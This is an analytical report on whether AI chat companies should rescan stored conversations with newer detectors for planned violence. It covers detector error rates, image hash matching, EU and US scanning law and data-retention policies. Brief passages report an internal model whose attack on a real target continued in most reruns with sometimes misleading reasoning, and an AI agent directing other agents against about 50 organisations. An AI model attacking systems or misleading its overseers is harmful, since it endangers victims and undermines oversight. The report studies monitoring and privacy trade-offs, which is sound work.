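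Raising the first detector's recall finds eight more dangerous chats but barely changes the burden on reviewers or harmless users. Cutting its false-positive rate to a tenth of its current level means reviewers read the chats of 900 fewer harmless users. A company rescanning a large archive therefore gains more from a detector that rarely flags harmless chats than from one that catches slightly more dangerous ones, unless the extra cases are very grave.

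The last row is the most doubtful because the original example assumes that the second detector rejects 999 of every 1,000 false alarms. These are harmless chats that the first detector flagged as dangerous, including crime novels, dark jokes and questions from worried parents. A second detector that analyzes the same text may well make the same mistakes. If it rejects only nine out of ten, 100,000 harmless chats remain, and reviewers would need more than 8,000 hours to check them.

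### Measured error rates

The closest thing to a measured false-positive rate comes from a rescan of chats that people had written. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges with Claude. The internal setting that switched off blocking also switched off logging of flagged chats, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw text.

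It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, and another 378 came from *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations whose content could be used for both harmless and harmful purposes.

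Even if all 1,197 flags were false alarms, they would amount to 0.0009% of the exchanges, about a hundredth of the rate in the invented example. At 0.0009%, the first detector alone would produce 9,000 alarms in a billion chats. This is encouraging for rescans, but the figure may not apply to violence, because dangerous biology probably has a more distinctive vocabulary than a planned attack on a crowd. The rate would also be higher per conversation, since one conversation can contain many exchanges.

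Recall is harder to establish. Sonnet 5 flagged 378 red-teaming transcripts, so it can recognise dangerous requests, but The Next Web doesn't report how many such transcripts the model missed. With that number, Anthropic would have had a ready-made test of recall, although red-teamers may write more bluntly than someone with a real plan.

Reading a random sample of unflagged chats would hardly help measure what a detector misses. In the billion-chat example, the first detector misses ten dangerous chats. Reviewers who read 10,000 of the chats it passed would have about one chance in 10,000 of finding any of the ten. To measure recall on such rare cases, a company has to plant realistic test conversations in the archive or use real ones it learned about another way, such as from the police.

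OpenAI's public detector scored 0.637 on threatening harassment, but that score cannot be converted into the number of false alarms a rescan for violence would raise at a given threshold. Anthropic's tests on the three incidents measure the share of actions flagged within transcripts already known to be bad. To predict what a rescan would produce, a company would need both recall and a false-positive rate for the same detector on the same chats, and none of these results provides both.

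### From company test logs to private chats

Anthropic could cope with a lower rate, seven runs in 481 million compared with 100 dangerous chats in a billion, because it was looking for something that had already happened and that usually leaves a trace. It could check whether a transcript contained an outside web address, and ask the organisation at the other end to confirm that someone had been in its systems. A rescan for planned violence has to detect an intention. The man's questions about gates and ambulances look the same whether he means to attack the fair or write about it. Attackers don't all leave a common sign that a simple program could use to rule out 98% of the archive.

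Anthropic could also question the models afterwards and run them again. The internal research model had stopped its attack once it realised its target was real, which looked like good judgement. But when Anthropic restarted the model from that moment many times, it stopped in only 5.5% of the repeats. Nobody can repeat the man's conversation in March with one sentence changed to see what he would do. A company could ask him what he meant, but that would tell him someone had read his conversation, and he might lie.

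The test logs were also unusually complete, recording every action the models took over 10 to 34 hours of work, along with written reasoning that was sometimes misleading but often useful. A chat contains only what a person chose to type. That person may have planned the rest on paper, with friends or in an account at another company, or may have dropped the idea.

Mistakes also do more harm when the scan covers people's chats. When Claude wrongly marks a test run as suspicious, an engineer loses some time. If a company with an archive of a billion chats used a first pass as broad as Anthropic's, it would flag 1.9% of them, or 19 million, nearly all from people who had done nothing wrong. Each false alarm that got through the second stage would put an innocent person's conversation in front of a reviewer who might call the police.

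## Earlier practice with stored images and email

Photo and email services automatically scanned private material long before chatbots existed, and some also rescan old material when they learn of a new threat. Most of this scanning is easier than finding planned violence, because the services usually look for a particular file that somebody has already confirmed as illegal or harmful.

### How hash matching works

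Hash matching compares files by short codes called hashes. If police seize a photo showing child abuse, an organisation such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of such material in the United States, can confirm that the photo is illegal and add its hash to a list. A photo service can then compare the hash of every picture users upload with the list, without needing its own copy of the illegal photo. If it finds a match, an employee can look at the picture, and the service can close the account and send a report.

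An *exact hash*, such as MD5, depends on every bit of the file, and identical copies always have the same hash. According to ICMEC, an international organisation for missing and exploited children, resizing a picture, editing it or saving it in another format changes the hash even when the picture looks the same. Exact hashes therefore miss every altered copy, though they almost never match the wrong picture.

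A *perceptual hash* depends on what a picture looks like. The most widely used is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009. Microsoft hasn't published the full method, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, describe the usual steps. Software shrinks the picture to a standard size, often turns it grey, and measures features such as how the brightness changes from one part to the next. The result is a row of numbers, and pictures that look alike have similar rows.

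To compare two hashes, researchers often subtract each number from its counterpart, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Real hashes are much longer, but suppose the listed photo has the hash (10, 20, 30) and a slightly cropped copy has (13, 24, 30). The distance between them is √(9 + 16 + 0), or 5. An unrelated photo with the hash (90, 20, 100) is about 106 away from the listed photo. The service treats any distance below its threshold as a match. With a threshold of 20, it would flag the cropped copy but not the unrelated photo. A higher threshold would catch copies that had been edited more heavily, but it would also flag more unrelated photos.

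PhotoDNA can't identify a person or an object in a picture, according to Microsoft's *Organizations, Businesses & Non-Profits*. It can only find copies of pictures on the list, so it can't detect a photo someone took yesterday.

### Why a growing list invites rescans

If a service checks an illegal picture before its hash is added to the list, the picture passes. Only a rescan will find it unless the user uploads or sends it again. Every update to the list may add hashes of pictures that the service has already checked and stored.

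If a service kept the hashes from its first check of stored images, it can compare them with new entries in a list of known illegal images without opening the pictures. This can take little computation, and it reveals nothing about the pictures that don't match. A true match is illegal regardless of the owner's explanation. Rescanning chats requires the full text, and a flag doesn't establish what the writer meant.

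No large provider appears to have announced publicly that it rescans its whole archive of stored pictures after each signature update, so the practice could be routine or rare. ICMEC writes that providers can match NCMEC's signatures against "the hashes of photos on their own services". That would include stored photos, but it describes a capability rather than any named company's practice. The *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which governs voluntary scanning of private messages for child abuse, mentions that some of this scanning uses "historical data". It gives no names or details, and the phrase may refer only to records of who contacted whom.

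### Known images, new images and grooming

Hash matching finds only known images, so companies use classifiers trained on examples to find new ones. *Grooming*, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes, appears mainly in text. Grooming detectors score a conversation for suspicious patterns, as a detector for planned violence would.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collected error rates from companies that scan messages in the EU, along with claims about particular tools.

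| What the detector looks for | Company or tool | Error rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known images | PhotoDNA | At most 1 in 50 billion | Pictures that match wrongly, according to its creator |
| Known images | Google's hash matching | 1.14% in 2023, 0.54% in 2024 | Flagged items that reviewers rejected |
| Child abuse material, all methods together | Meta | 0.32% in 2023, 0.12% in 2024 | Items restored and account actions reversed, as a share of all items acted on |
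| New images | Thorn's classifier | 1% at one setting | Flagged pictures that are harmless, according to its maker |
| Grooming and new images | Yubo | 20% in 2023, 13% in 2024 | Flagged cases in which moderators took no action |

Google's figures come from hash matching in everyday use. Reviewers rejected 18 of 1,576 flagged items in 2023 and 10 of 1,834 in 2024, so precision was about 99%. Meta's error rate is probably an underestimate, because it depends on users appealing, and a user who has lost an account may not bother. In 2023, Meta restored about 4.6% of the items that users appealed.

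Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, identified 3,742 cases of grooming in 2024. It had the highest error rate, but its precision of 87% is still far above the 7.5% in the earlier example of a billion chats. One reason may be that grooming is more common on an app for young people. Grooming also happens in the conversation itself, and the adult's messages to the child can be the offence, whereas someone who plans an attack may reveal very little of it to a chatbot.

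The Commission also cites research in which machine learning detected grooming with 92% accuracy. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, including decisions not to flag harmless chats. If one chat in 1,000 were dangerous, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

The report confuses two of these measures when it describes the classifier from Thorn, a US charity, and equates a precision of 99% with "a 0.1% false positive rate". A precision of 99% means that one flag in 100 is wrong. The share of harmless pictures flagged at that precision depends on how common illegal pictures are. Both numbers could be true only if at least 9% of the pictures in the test were illegal. Illegal pictures are far rarer in everyday use. Microsoft identified only 0.00027% of the 9.6 billion items it processed in 2024 as abuse material.

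The figure of one in 50 billion also has a weak basis. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced it to a 2019 document by Farid, PhotoDNA's co-developer, that doesn't explain how he reached it. ICMEC gives one in 10 billion. The two researchers used PhotoDNA to compare about 200,000 photos of celebrities' faces with one another. At the stricter of two thresholds that earlier research had recommended, it made one false match but missed 24.1% of the matches it should have found. At the looser threshold, it made 32 false matches and missed 17.8%. The researchers had no access to real abuse images, and Microsoft keeps its thresholds secret, so the rates in practice may differ.

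One false match in that test is a low rate, because comparing 200,000 photos with one another takes about 20 billion comparisons. At the same rate, a service that rescanned a billion stored pictures for 10,000 new entries on its list would make 10 trillion comparisons and get 500 false matches. Farid's figure seems to imply far fewer, since the standard that he, Microsoft and NCMEC set in 2008 allowed one error per 50 billion pictures, however long the list. An employee could check 500 pictures in a morning, but if the service reported matches automatically, 500 innocent people might come to the attention of the police.

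### What US law requires

Under section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, a provider that gains actual knowledge of apparent child abuse material must report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible. The section explicitly does not require providers to monitor their users or search for such material. Microsoft's *How PhotoDNA for Video is being used to fight online child exploitation* (2018) cites the reporting duty when it says that the company reports all known material it finds.

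The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of children. It also raised the fines for companies that knowingly fail to report, and required companies to preserve reported material for one year instead of 90 days. NCMEC's grooming reports concerning the EU rose from 32,303 in 2023 to 106,069 in 2024, and the new duty may explain part of the increase.

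A company doesn't have to rescan its archive, but if it does and confirms an illegal picture, it has to report it, even if the picture is five years old. US courts disagree about when police need a warrant to open a matched file that no employee has viewed. Section 2258A doesn't require companies to report planned attacks. OpenAI judged the Tumbler Ridge account by a referral rule it had written itself, and a chat company that rescans for violence would have to decide in advance what to do with a match.

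### Apple's plan to check photos on the phone

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known child abuse images as users uploaded them to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone itself would compute a perceptual hash called NeuralHash and compare it with an encrypted list. Apple could open the matching photos only after an account had passed a threshold, which its engineers put at about 30 matches. An employee would review them before Apple reported anyone. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

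Critics objected that Apple was building a search tool into devices people owned, and that governments might later demand additions to the list. Users had no practical way to check what the list contained. Researchers soon showed that they could alter a harmless picture to have the same hash as an illegal one, so someone could get an innocent person flagged by sending them such pictures. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and had abandoned it by December 2022, according to the dated links in Tsai (2025), *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*.

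Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later found that different, unaltered photos of faces could also share a NeuralHash code. Apple reproduced their results. The threshold of 30 would have kept most of these false matches from reaching reviewers, but perhaps not as reliably as Apple estimated. A person's photos tend to resemble one another, so someone with one false match may be more likely to have others.

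A chat company could likewise act only when an account has several worrying conversations. This would spare many novelists, but it would also miss the man who asked about the fair, if he were dangerous, because he had only one conversation. The objection about the list is stronger for language models, because users would be even less likely to notice if staff rewrote a model's instructions.

### The father who photographed his son for a doctor

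In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom The New York Times called Mark, noticed that his toddler's groin was swollen. A nurse asked for photos before a video appointment. His phone copied them automatically to Google's servers, and two days later Google disabled his account for "harmful content". A classifier had flagged the photos, which hash matching could not have caught because they were new. Google reported him to NCMEC.

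The most troubling events in the paper's account, published in August 2022, came after the classifier's mistake. Google's human reviewers did not correct the error, and they also flagged a video in Mark's account that showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. San Francisco police obtained his searches, location history, messages and photos from Google and concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google still refused to restore the account. Mark lost years of email and photos. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his phone company. A father in Texas had a similar experience at about the same time.

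Mark could show what the photos were for because the appointment was recent and the doctor had prescribed antibiotics. If Google ran a better classifier over every family photo it stores, the scan would include pictures from much earlier illnesses, and some parents would no longer have the messages that explained them. Someone who wrote a violent story for a class three years ago might have the same trouble proving why they wrote it.

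### The EU's temporary permission

EU rules on the confidentiality of communications have covered messaging and webmail since December 2020. They would normally prevent a provider from scanning private messages, so Regulation 2021/1232 created a temporary exception that let providers search voluntarily for child abuse. The exception was due to expire on 3 April 2026. The European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026) records that the Commission asked for two more years, but Parliament rejected the extension on 26 March by 311 votes to 228. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern the same day.

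The exception lapsed, and for almost four months providers had no specific EU legal framework for voluntary detection, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. The Council, which represents national governments, then sought a renewal again. On 9 July a majority in Parliament again opposed it but fell short of the 360 votes needed to block it, according to B.T.'s *EU forlænger ordning med scanning af beskeder for overgrebsmateriale* (2026). The Council gave final approval on 23 July. Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026) lists the resulting law as Regulation 2026/1881, published on 28 July. It is in force until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

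On 2 December 2026 there was still no agreement on important points of the permanent EU law (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*), and a negotiating session was due on 8 December. Parliament wants providers to scan only particular users, and only with a judge's approval, but the Council and Commission disagree (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). At least nine governments want providers to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming, while Parliament would allow searches only for known images (anoni.net community, 2026, *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*). Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, publicised in Breyer's *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026).

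The temporary regulation covers services that carry messages between people, so it probably doesn't apply to someone's conversation with a chatbot. Its conditions would still be hard for a chat rescan to meet. Software that scans text must not be "able to deduce the substance of the content" and may only detect patterns that point to possible abuse. A language model that reads a whole conversation and judges what the writer meant would violate this condition.

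The regulation also requires a person to confirm a new image or a suspected case of grooming before the provider reports it, but doesn't require this for known images. A chat about an attack is always new in this sense. Providers must delete data that they no longer strictly need for detection, including when they find nothing suspicious. They may keep suspected material for at most 12 months, whereas the one-year period in US law is a minimum. A provider therefore probably can't keep messages just to check them with a future detector, although it could still have messages that it stores for its users.

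After four years of permitted scanning, the European Commission could not say definitively whether the exception was proportionate. It found "no indications" that the exception was disproportionate, but companies and governments had supplied incomplete data. A company that wants to defend its rescans later should record from the start how many private conversations its staff open and what results.

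### Email threats found after delivery

Email security has the clearest examples of routine rescans. Microsoft's business email service has a feature called *zero-hour auto purge* that rechecks delivered mail. If a link looked harmless when an email arrived, but Microsoft later learns that the page steals passwords, the feature finds the message and moves it out of the inbox. According to Microsoft's documentation, the feature covers the previous 48 hours. It removes messages with malware or password-stealing links even if the recipient has read them, but moves ordinary spam only if it is unread.

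The feature protects the person whose mailbox it searches, who is the likely victim, and it removes the danger without accusing anyone. If it mistakenly quarantines a legitimate message, such as an invoice, an administrator can usually find and release the message. A chat rescan looks for danger from the account's owner, and no automatic step can remove that danger. The company can only close the account, contact the user or call someone else.

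The 48-hour limit also suits email better than chats. Many people click on a bad link soon after it arrives, so removing the message a month later would do little good. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account eight months before the attack, and a two-day window would have closed long before the attack took place. Still, the email example shows that a company can run rescans every day without searching everything it has stored, and can choose a window that fits the harm.

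### Old malware and new rules

Security researchers rescan much older files. VirusTotal, a service owned by Google, keeps suspicious files submitted for checking. Its Retrohunt feature lets paying subscribers run new rules, written in a language called YARA, over months of old submissions. Suppose an analyst finds a new spy program in September and notices an unusual spelling mistake in one of its error messages. She writes a rule that flags any program with that mistake and runs it over the older files. If it flags a file from March, she knows the attackers were active six months earlier than anyone thought.

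This is technically very close to a chat rescan. The rule is newer than the files, and it can find variants that no exact hash would match. Analysts can also test a new rule on harmless files first to see how many false alarms to expect. A chat company could do the same with conversations that its reviewers have judged harmless, as long as the collection included enough crime fiction and dark humour to resemble the real archive.

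A false match on VirusTotal wastes some of the analyst's time, but it doesn't normally put suspicion on the person who submitted the file, who may well be the victim. Privacy problems do occur, because people sometimes submit confidential documents by mistake and other subscribers can then download them. But the archive consists mainly of files that people submitted for inspection, whereas people rarely write to chatbots because they want a security check.

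### Advertising in Gmail and a government search at Yahoo

From 2004 to 2017, Google's software also scanned the text of messages in free Gmail accounts to choose advertisements. Google argued that no person read the mail and that the process resembled spam filtering. Opponents replied that people who wrote to Gmail addresses from other services had never accepted Google's terms. In June 2017, Google announced that it would stop using email content for advertising, but it continued to scan for spam and malware. Many people who accepted spam filtering disliked having the same messages scanned to sell them things. A chat company that defends its archive as a safety measure would weaken that defence if it also searched the archive for commercial purposes.

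Reuters reported in October 2016 that Yahoo had built a program the year before to search all its customers' incoming mail for information that US intelligence officials had specified. Yahoo's security staff found the program and at first thought hackers had installed it. The company called the report misleading and said that the mail scanning it described did not exist on its systems. The New York Times then reported that Yahoo had acted under a secret court order and had modified an existing filter for spam, malware and child abuse images to look for a digital signature that officials had linked to a state-backed foreign terrorist organisation.

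The program searched mail as it arrived. If the Times account is right, a system built to protect users needed only a new search target to serve an intelligence agency. The same change to a rescanning system could expose years of stored conversations at once. Critics of Apple's plan had feared this kind of change. When the detector is a language model, it can look for almost anything, so technical limits offer little protection. Protection would have to come from rules about who may change the detector's instructions and from records that someone outside the company can inspect.

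### The precedents compared with a chat rescan

Grooming detection is the closest precedent for rescanning for planned violence, because both depend on what a conversation means and both can lead to an accusation. The email and malware systems are better examples of routine rescanning, but they rarely lead to accusations against the people whose files they search.

| Practice | How definite is the target? | Does it accuse a person? | Who sees the content? | What does an error cost? | Does the law provide for it? |
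|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching known abuse images | Very: a listed picture or a close copy | Yes, the account holder | Often a reviewer, then NCMEC and perhaps police | A lost account or a police inquiry | US law requires reports but not searches; the EU permits scanning until April 2028 |
| Detecting new images or grooming | Less: a classifier's judgement | Yes, the account holder | A reviewer, then NCMEC and perhaps police | The same, with more errors | As above, but the EU requires human confirmation before a report |
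| Purging delivered email | Fairly: a known bad link, file or pattern | Rarely, and not the recipient | Usually only software, sometimes an administrator | A missing message, usually recoverable | Mostly a matter of contract |
| Searching old malware samples | Fairly: a written rule | Not normally the submitter | Security researchers | An analyst's time, or a wrong theory about an attack | Mostly a matter of contract |
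| Gmail scanning for advertising | Hardly: any topic that might sell something | No | Only software, according to Google | An irrelevant or intrusive advertisement | Google relied on its terms, which users challenged in court |
| Yahoo's 2015 search | Reportedly very: one digital signature | Potentially | Reportedly the FBI, for matching mail | Secret government attention | Reportedly a secret court order |
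| Rescanning chats for planned violence | Hardly: an intention behind ordinary words | Yes, the user | A reviewer and perhaps police | A lost account or police at the door | No law written for the purpose appears to exist |

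## How long conversations are kept and which remain to be scanned

Microsoft's email service rechecks only the last 48 hours of mail, although most mailboxes go back years. Chat companies often have less choice about how far back to go, because a new detector can scan only the text they still have. How much they keep depends on the product, the user's settings, and whether an earlier detector flagged the conversation.

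### Retention periods at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic stores an ordinary chat with Claude on a consumer plan until the user deletes it. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, it removes a deleted chat from the user's history immediately and from its back-end systems within 30 days. But if an automated safety system has flagged the chat as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven years.

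Many business customers use Claude through an API, which lets their own software send prompts to the model. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a 30-day limit for storing these customers' data, whether or not anyone asks for deletion, with the same exceptions for flagged chats. OpenAI also keeps its abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

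The ChatGPT and Gemini rows below give the terms that OpenAI and Google published in 2025. The others were current in late 2026.

| Product | Ordinary chats | What the company may keep longer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Flagged text for 2 years, safety scores for 7, training copies and user feedback for 5 |
| Claude API | 30 days | Flagged text for 2 years, safety scores for 7, user feedback for 5 |
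| ChatGPT, consumer plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Chats needed for security or legal reasons, and chats stripped of identifying details |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Logs needed for legal reasons or to prevent harm, and content stored by some features until the customer deletes it |
| Google's Gemini apps | 18 months by default, though users can choose 3 or 36 months or no limit | Chats that human reviewers have read, for up to 3 years |

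Some of the conversations kept longest would do little to help a company stop an attack, because the company might not be able to tell who wrote them. Anthropic keeps copies for training only if the user allows it, and it removes identifying details from those copies. Google separates reviewed chats from the user's account. A new detector could still count the threatening conversations in these collections.

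One archive of old, mostly unflagged conversations holds transcripts of some workplace sessions with Claude Code and Cowork, two tools that run on employees' own computers. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a default retention period of six years. Employers can shorten it to as little as 30 days, and Anthropic warns that nobody can recover the data after the period ends. The six-year default applies to a service that employers use for their own compliance checks, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it would run a new safety detector over the transcripts.

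### The old detector's misses disappear first

Suppose three people write to a chatbot in March, and the company follows Anthropic's consumer rules. The first is the man who asks about his town's fair. The second asks similar questions about a concert. The third asks about a football match and adds that the crowd deserves whatever happens to it. The detector in use in March flags only the football chat. On 15 September, the company gets a new detector that would flag all three.

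| Chat | Flagged in March? | What the user does | What remains on 15 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fair | No | Keeps it | The full text |
| The concert | No | Deletes it on 1 April | Nothing, since the text was gone by 1 May |
| The football match | Yes | Deletes it on 1 April | Probably the full text, which the company may keep until March 2028 |

The new detector could have helped most with the concert chat, which nobody had noticed, but that text no longer exists. The football chat survives because the old detector flagged it. This is a *selection effect*, because what remains in the archive depends partly on the old detector's results, which the company now wants to correct.

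The effect also makes old detectors look better than they were. Suppose 100 people wrote dangerous chats in March, and the old detector flagged 60, a recall of 60%. By September half of all users have deleted their chats. The company still has the 60 flagged chats but only 20 of the 40 it missed. A perfect new detector would find only these 80 dangerous chats, and the company might conclude that its old detector had caught 60 of 80, or 75%. If nine in ten of the people it missed had deleted their chats, only four of those chats would remain, and the old detector's recall would appear to be 94%.

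A company that records how many chats users delete can partly correct for this. If users have deleted half the unflagged chats, the 20 missed chats that remain suggest there were originally about 40. But this estimate relies on dangerous users deleting their chats as often as everyone else, and people planning a crime have an obvious reason to delete theirs more often.

The effect is stronger for API traffic, because deletion doesn't depend on the customer. Unflagged text is deleted after 30 days, except for anything the customer chose to store through particular features. If the company installs a new detector every 180 days, each new detector can scan only about one in six of the conversations held since the previous one was installed. Of the older traffic, little remains to be rescanned beyond what earlier detectors flagged.

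### Why a stored score cannot replace the text

Anthropic may keep the football chat's safety scores for five years after it deletes the text. It also keeps its safety classifiers' results for customers with zero data retention, whose text it normally doesn't store. A company might be able to search these old scores instead of the conversations, which would be cheaper and more private.

But a score contains very little information. If a company keeps one score to two decimal places for each of a billion chats, the score can take only 101 values, so on average about ten million chats share each value. A football fan's rant or a question about kitchen knives might also have the man's score of 0.31. OpenAI's public detector gives thirteen scores, which would separate the chats better, but none measures whether someone asked about crowds and then about ambulances.

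Old picture hashes stay useful because they always serve to check whether a picture is a copy of a listed one, but a new chat detector may look for something nobody thought to measure when the chat was stored. Companies could instead store *embeddings*, which are long lists of numbers that capture much of a text's meaning, and train new classifiers to search them. However, software can sometimes reconstruct the original words from an embedding, so keeping one after a user deletes the chat would be close to keeping the chat itself.

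Old scores still have some use. They might show that one account scored just under the threshold twenty times, which could justify a closer look at whatever text from that account remains.

### The 2026 dispute over business data

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models, beginning with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, took effect on 9 June 2026. It overrode zero data retention for customers using those models, so that Anthropic could catch attacks spread over many requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example of such an attack from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Either conversation on its own could be ordinary research.

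*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen login details from one session to the next. A detector that checked one request at a time could easily have missed that the requests were connected.

Anthropic tried to reassure customers by limiting who could read the stored text. By default, no employee can open it. A small group of approved reviewers can read a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags it, and each access goes into a log they can't alter. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses still declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, refused to run its verified tests on the model because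 they would have exposed its private questions.

Other customers had legal and contractual reasons. Law firms hold privileged documents, and drug companies handle safety reports that only certain people may see. Customers also told Anthropic that adding another company that stores sensitive data can mean notifying every client and changing contracts. In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic conceded that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule and that it could hurt the business, but called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

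On 19 August OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention with its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, which checks related requests together but leaves the text in storage that the customer controls. On 1 September Anthropic announced a similar design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

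That concession weakens Anthropic's earlier claim that storage was essential. For about twelve weeks, it let some customers use models it considered risky without storing the text it had said it needed. These customers were probably low-risk, since they included banks and other large companies, but Anthropic had cited stolen login details as one of the dangers, and a thief can misuse a bank's login too. Later detectors can't search that traffic, except for any that Anthropic kept because a system flagged it at the time.

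Both designs have since moved beyond a preview. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) dates the public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to 23 November. The beta did not then support Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service that sells access to Claude. OpenAI's developer documentation now lists Private Safety Processing as an option for approved customers and refers to a technical white paper.

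### What a later detector could reach

The arrangements differ in where the text is and who can read it.

| Arrangement | Where the text is and who controls the keys | Could a later detector read old text? | What the AI company learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or a cloud provider; eligible customers can add their own key | Yes, for 30 days, or longer if flagged | Approved reviewers can read flagged text |
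| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud storage, under the customer's key | Yes, within the stored window | What the customer reports after reviewing an alert |
| OpenAI's zero data retention alone | Nowhere, except images flagged as possible child abuse | No | A limited signal from checks on single interactions |
| The same with Private Safety Processing | In storage that the customer controls | Probably, while the text remains there | The type and severity of an alert |
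| OpenAI's Private Retention | Encrypted on OpenAI's servers | Yes, while OpenAI keeps it | Alerts, with no human review unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI | Only flagged text | Staff can read flagged text |

The last two rows show that OpenAI's promise has conditions. OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer if it gives written notice. It may then keep that customer's text under Private Retention. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead choose Safety Retention, which stores only what its classifiers flag. The selection effect is therefore strongest under Safety Retention, because any text the classifiers miss is lost immediately.

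Private Retention is better for finding an old detector's mistakes. For at least some of its services, OpenAI may keep flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated review. If the sample is random, which OpenAI doesn't specify, OpenAI could run a new detector on it to estimate how much the old one missed. Three missed attacks in a 1% sample would suggest about 300 in all, though with a wide margin of error. The sample would probably contain no examples of dangers as rare as a planned shooting.

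Neither company has promised to rerun every improved detector over the stored text. Upgraded Anthropic systems could rescan whatever traffic is still in their rolling window. But Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* says that a customer that encrypts data with its own key can remove Anthropic's access, which would end any rescan of that data. This protection is reasonable for a hospital, though it would also help an intruder who had gained control of the customer's systems.

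It is also unclear whether Anthropic keeps flagged text. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the text has moved to the customer's storage, and that none of their staff can review it. But in its developer documentation, Anthropic reserves the right to keep flagged text for up to two years, even under zero data retention, and does not clearly exempt the new system. Customers should ask which rule applies to them.

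A design that stops staff from reading conversations may still let software read them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that the software has to decrypt a conversation to analyse it. When that comparison appeared in August, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

This dispute doesn't affect the man who asked about the fair. OpenAI's zero data retention doesn't cover its Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans, and Anthropic's doesn't cover its consumer plans. Conversations on these plans stay in storage until users delete them, which makes consumer archives the largest set of conversations to rescan and probably the most personal.

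### Storage limitation and the case for keeping everything

Detectors can't search deleted conversations, and nobody knows what detectors will be able to recognise in two years. Storage is also fairly cheap. Someone who cares only about finding as many dangerous conversations as possible would therefore keep every conversation.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) rules out that argument in its simplest form. Article 5(1)(e) allows a company to keep data that identifies people for "no longer than is necessary" for its purposes, with an exception for research, statistics and archives in the public interest. Lawyers call this rule *storage limitation*. It sets no number of days, but the company must be able to show that it complies. (*Purpose limitation*, a separate rule, governs whether the company may use old data for something new.)

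How long storage is necessary depends on its purpose. If a company stores a chat so that the user can continue it, it needs the text until the user deletes it. If it wants to detect attacks spread over many requests, it can argue for a few weeks, and Anthropic chose 30 days. But if it wants to test every conversation with any detector invented later, the text never stops being necessary and the rule would have no effect, which a regulator would be unlikely to accept. Even a month can be hard to justify, since The Next Web considers storage by the provider awkward to approve under the GDPR and the stricter rules for health and financial records.

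The Court of Justice of the EU applied storage limitation in 2022 in a case about Digi, a Hungarian internet provider. Digi had copied customer data into a test database to fix a fault, then forgot to delete the copy when the work was done. About a year and a half after Digi made the copy, a hacker accessed the data of roughly 322,000 people in it. The court held that a company may not keep such a copy longer than it needs for the tests. A chat company could give a better reason for keeping old conversations, but it would still have to explain why that reason justifies keeping them for as long as it does.

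Evidence from rescans could help in choosing how long to keep chats. If 19 of 20 useful matches in the first year came from chats less than 90 days old, that would support keeping chats for 90 days and weaken the case for five years. No company has published such figures for planned violence. The eight months between the ban and the attack in Tumbler Ridge suggest that 30 days can be too short, but that is only one case, and OpenAI had already flagged the account.

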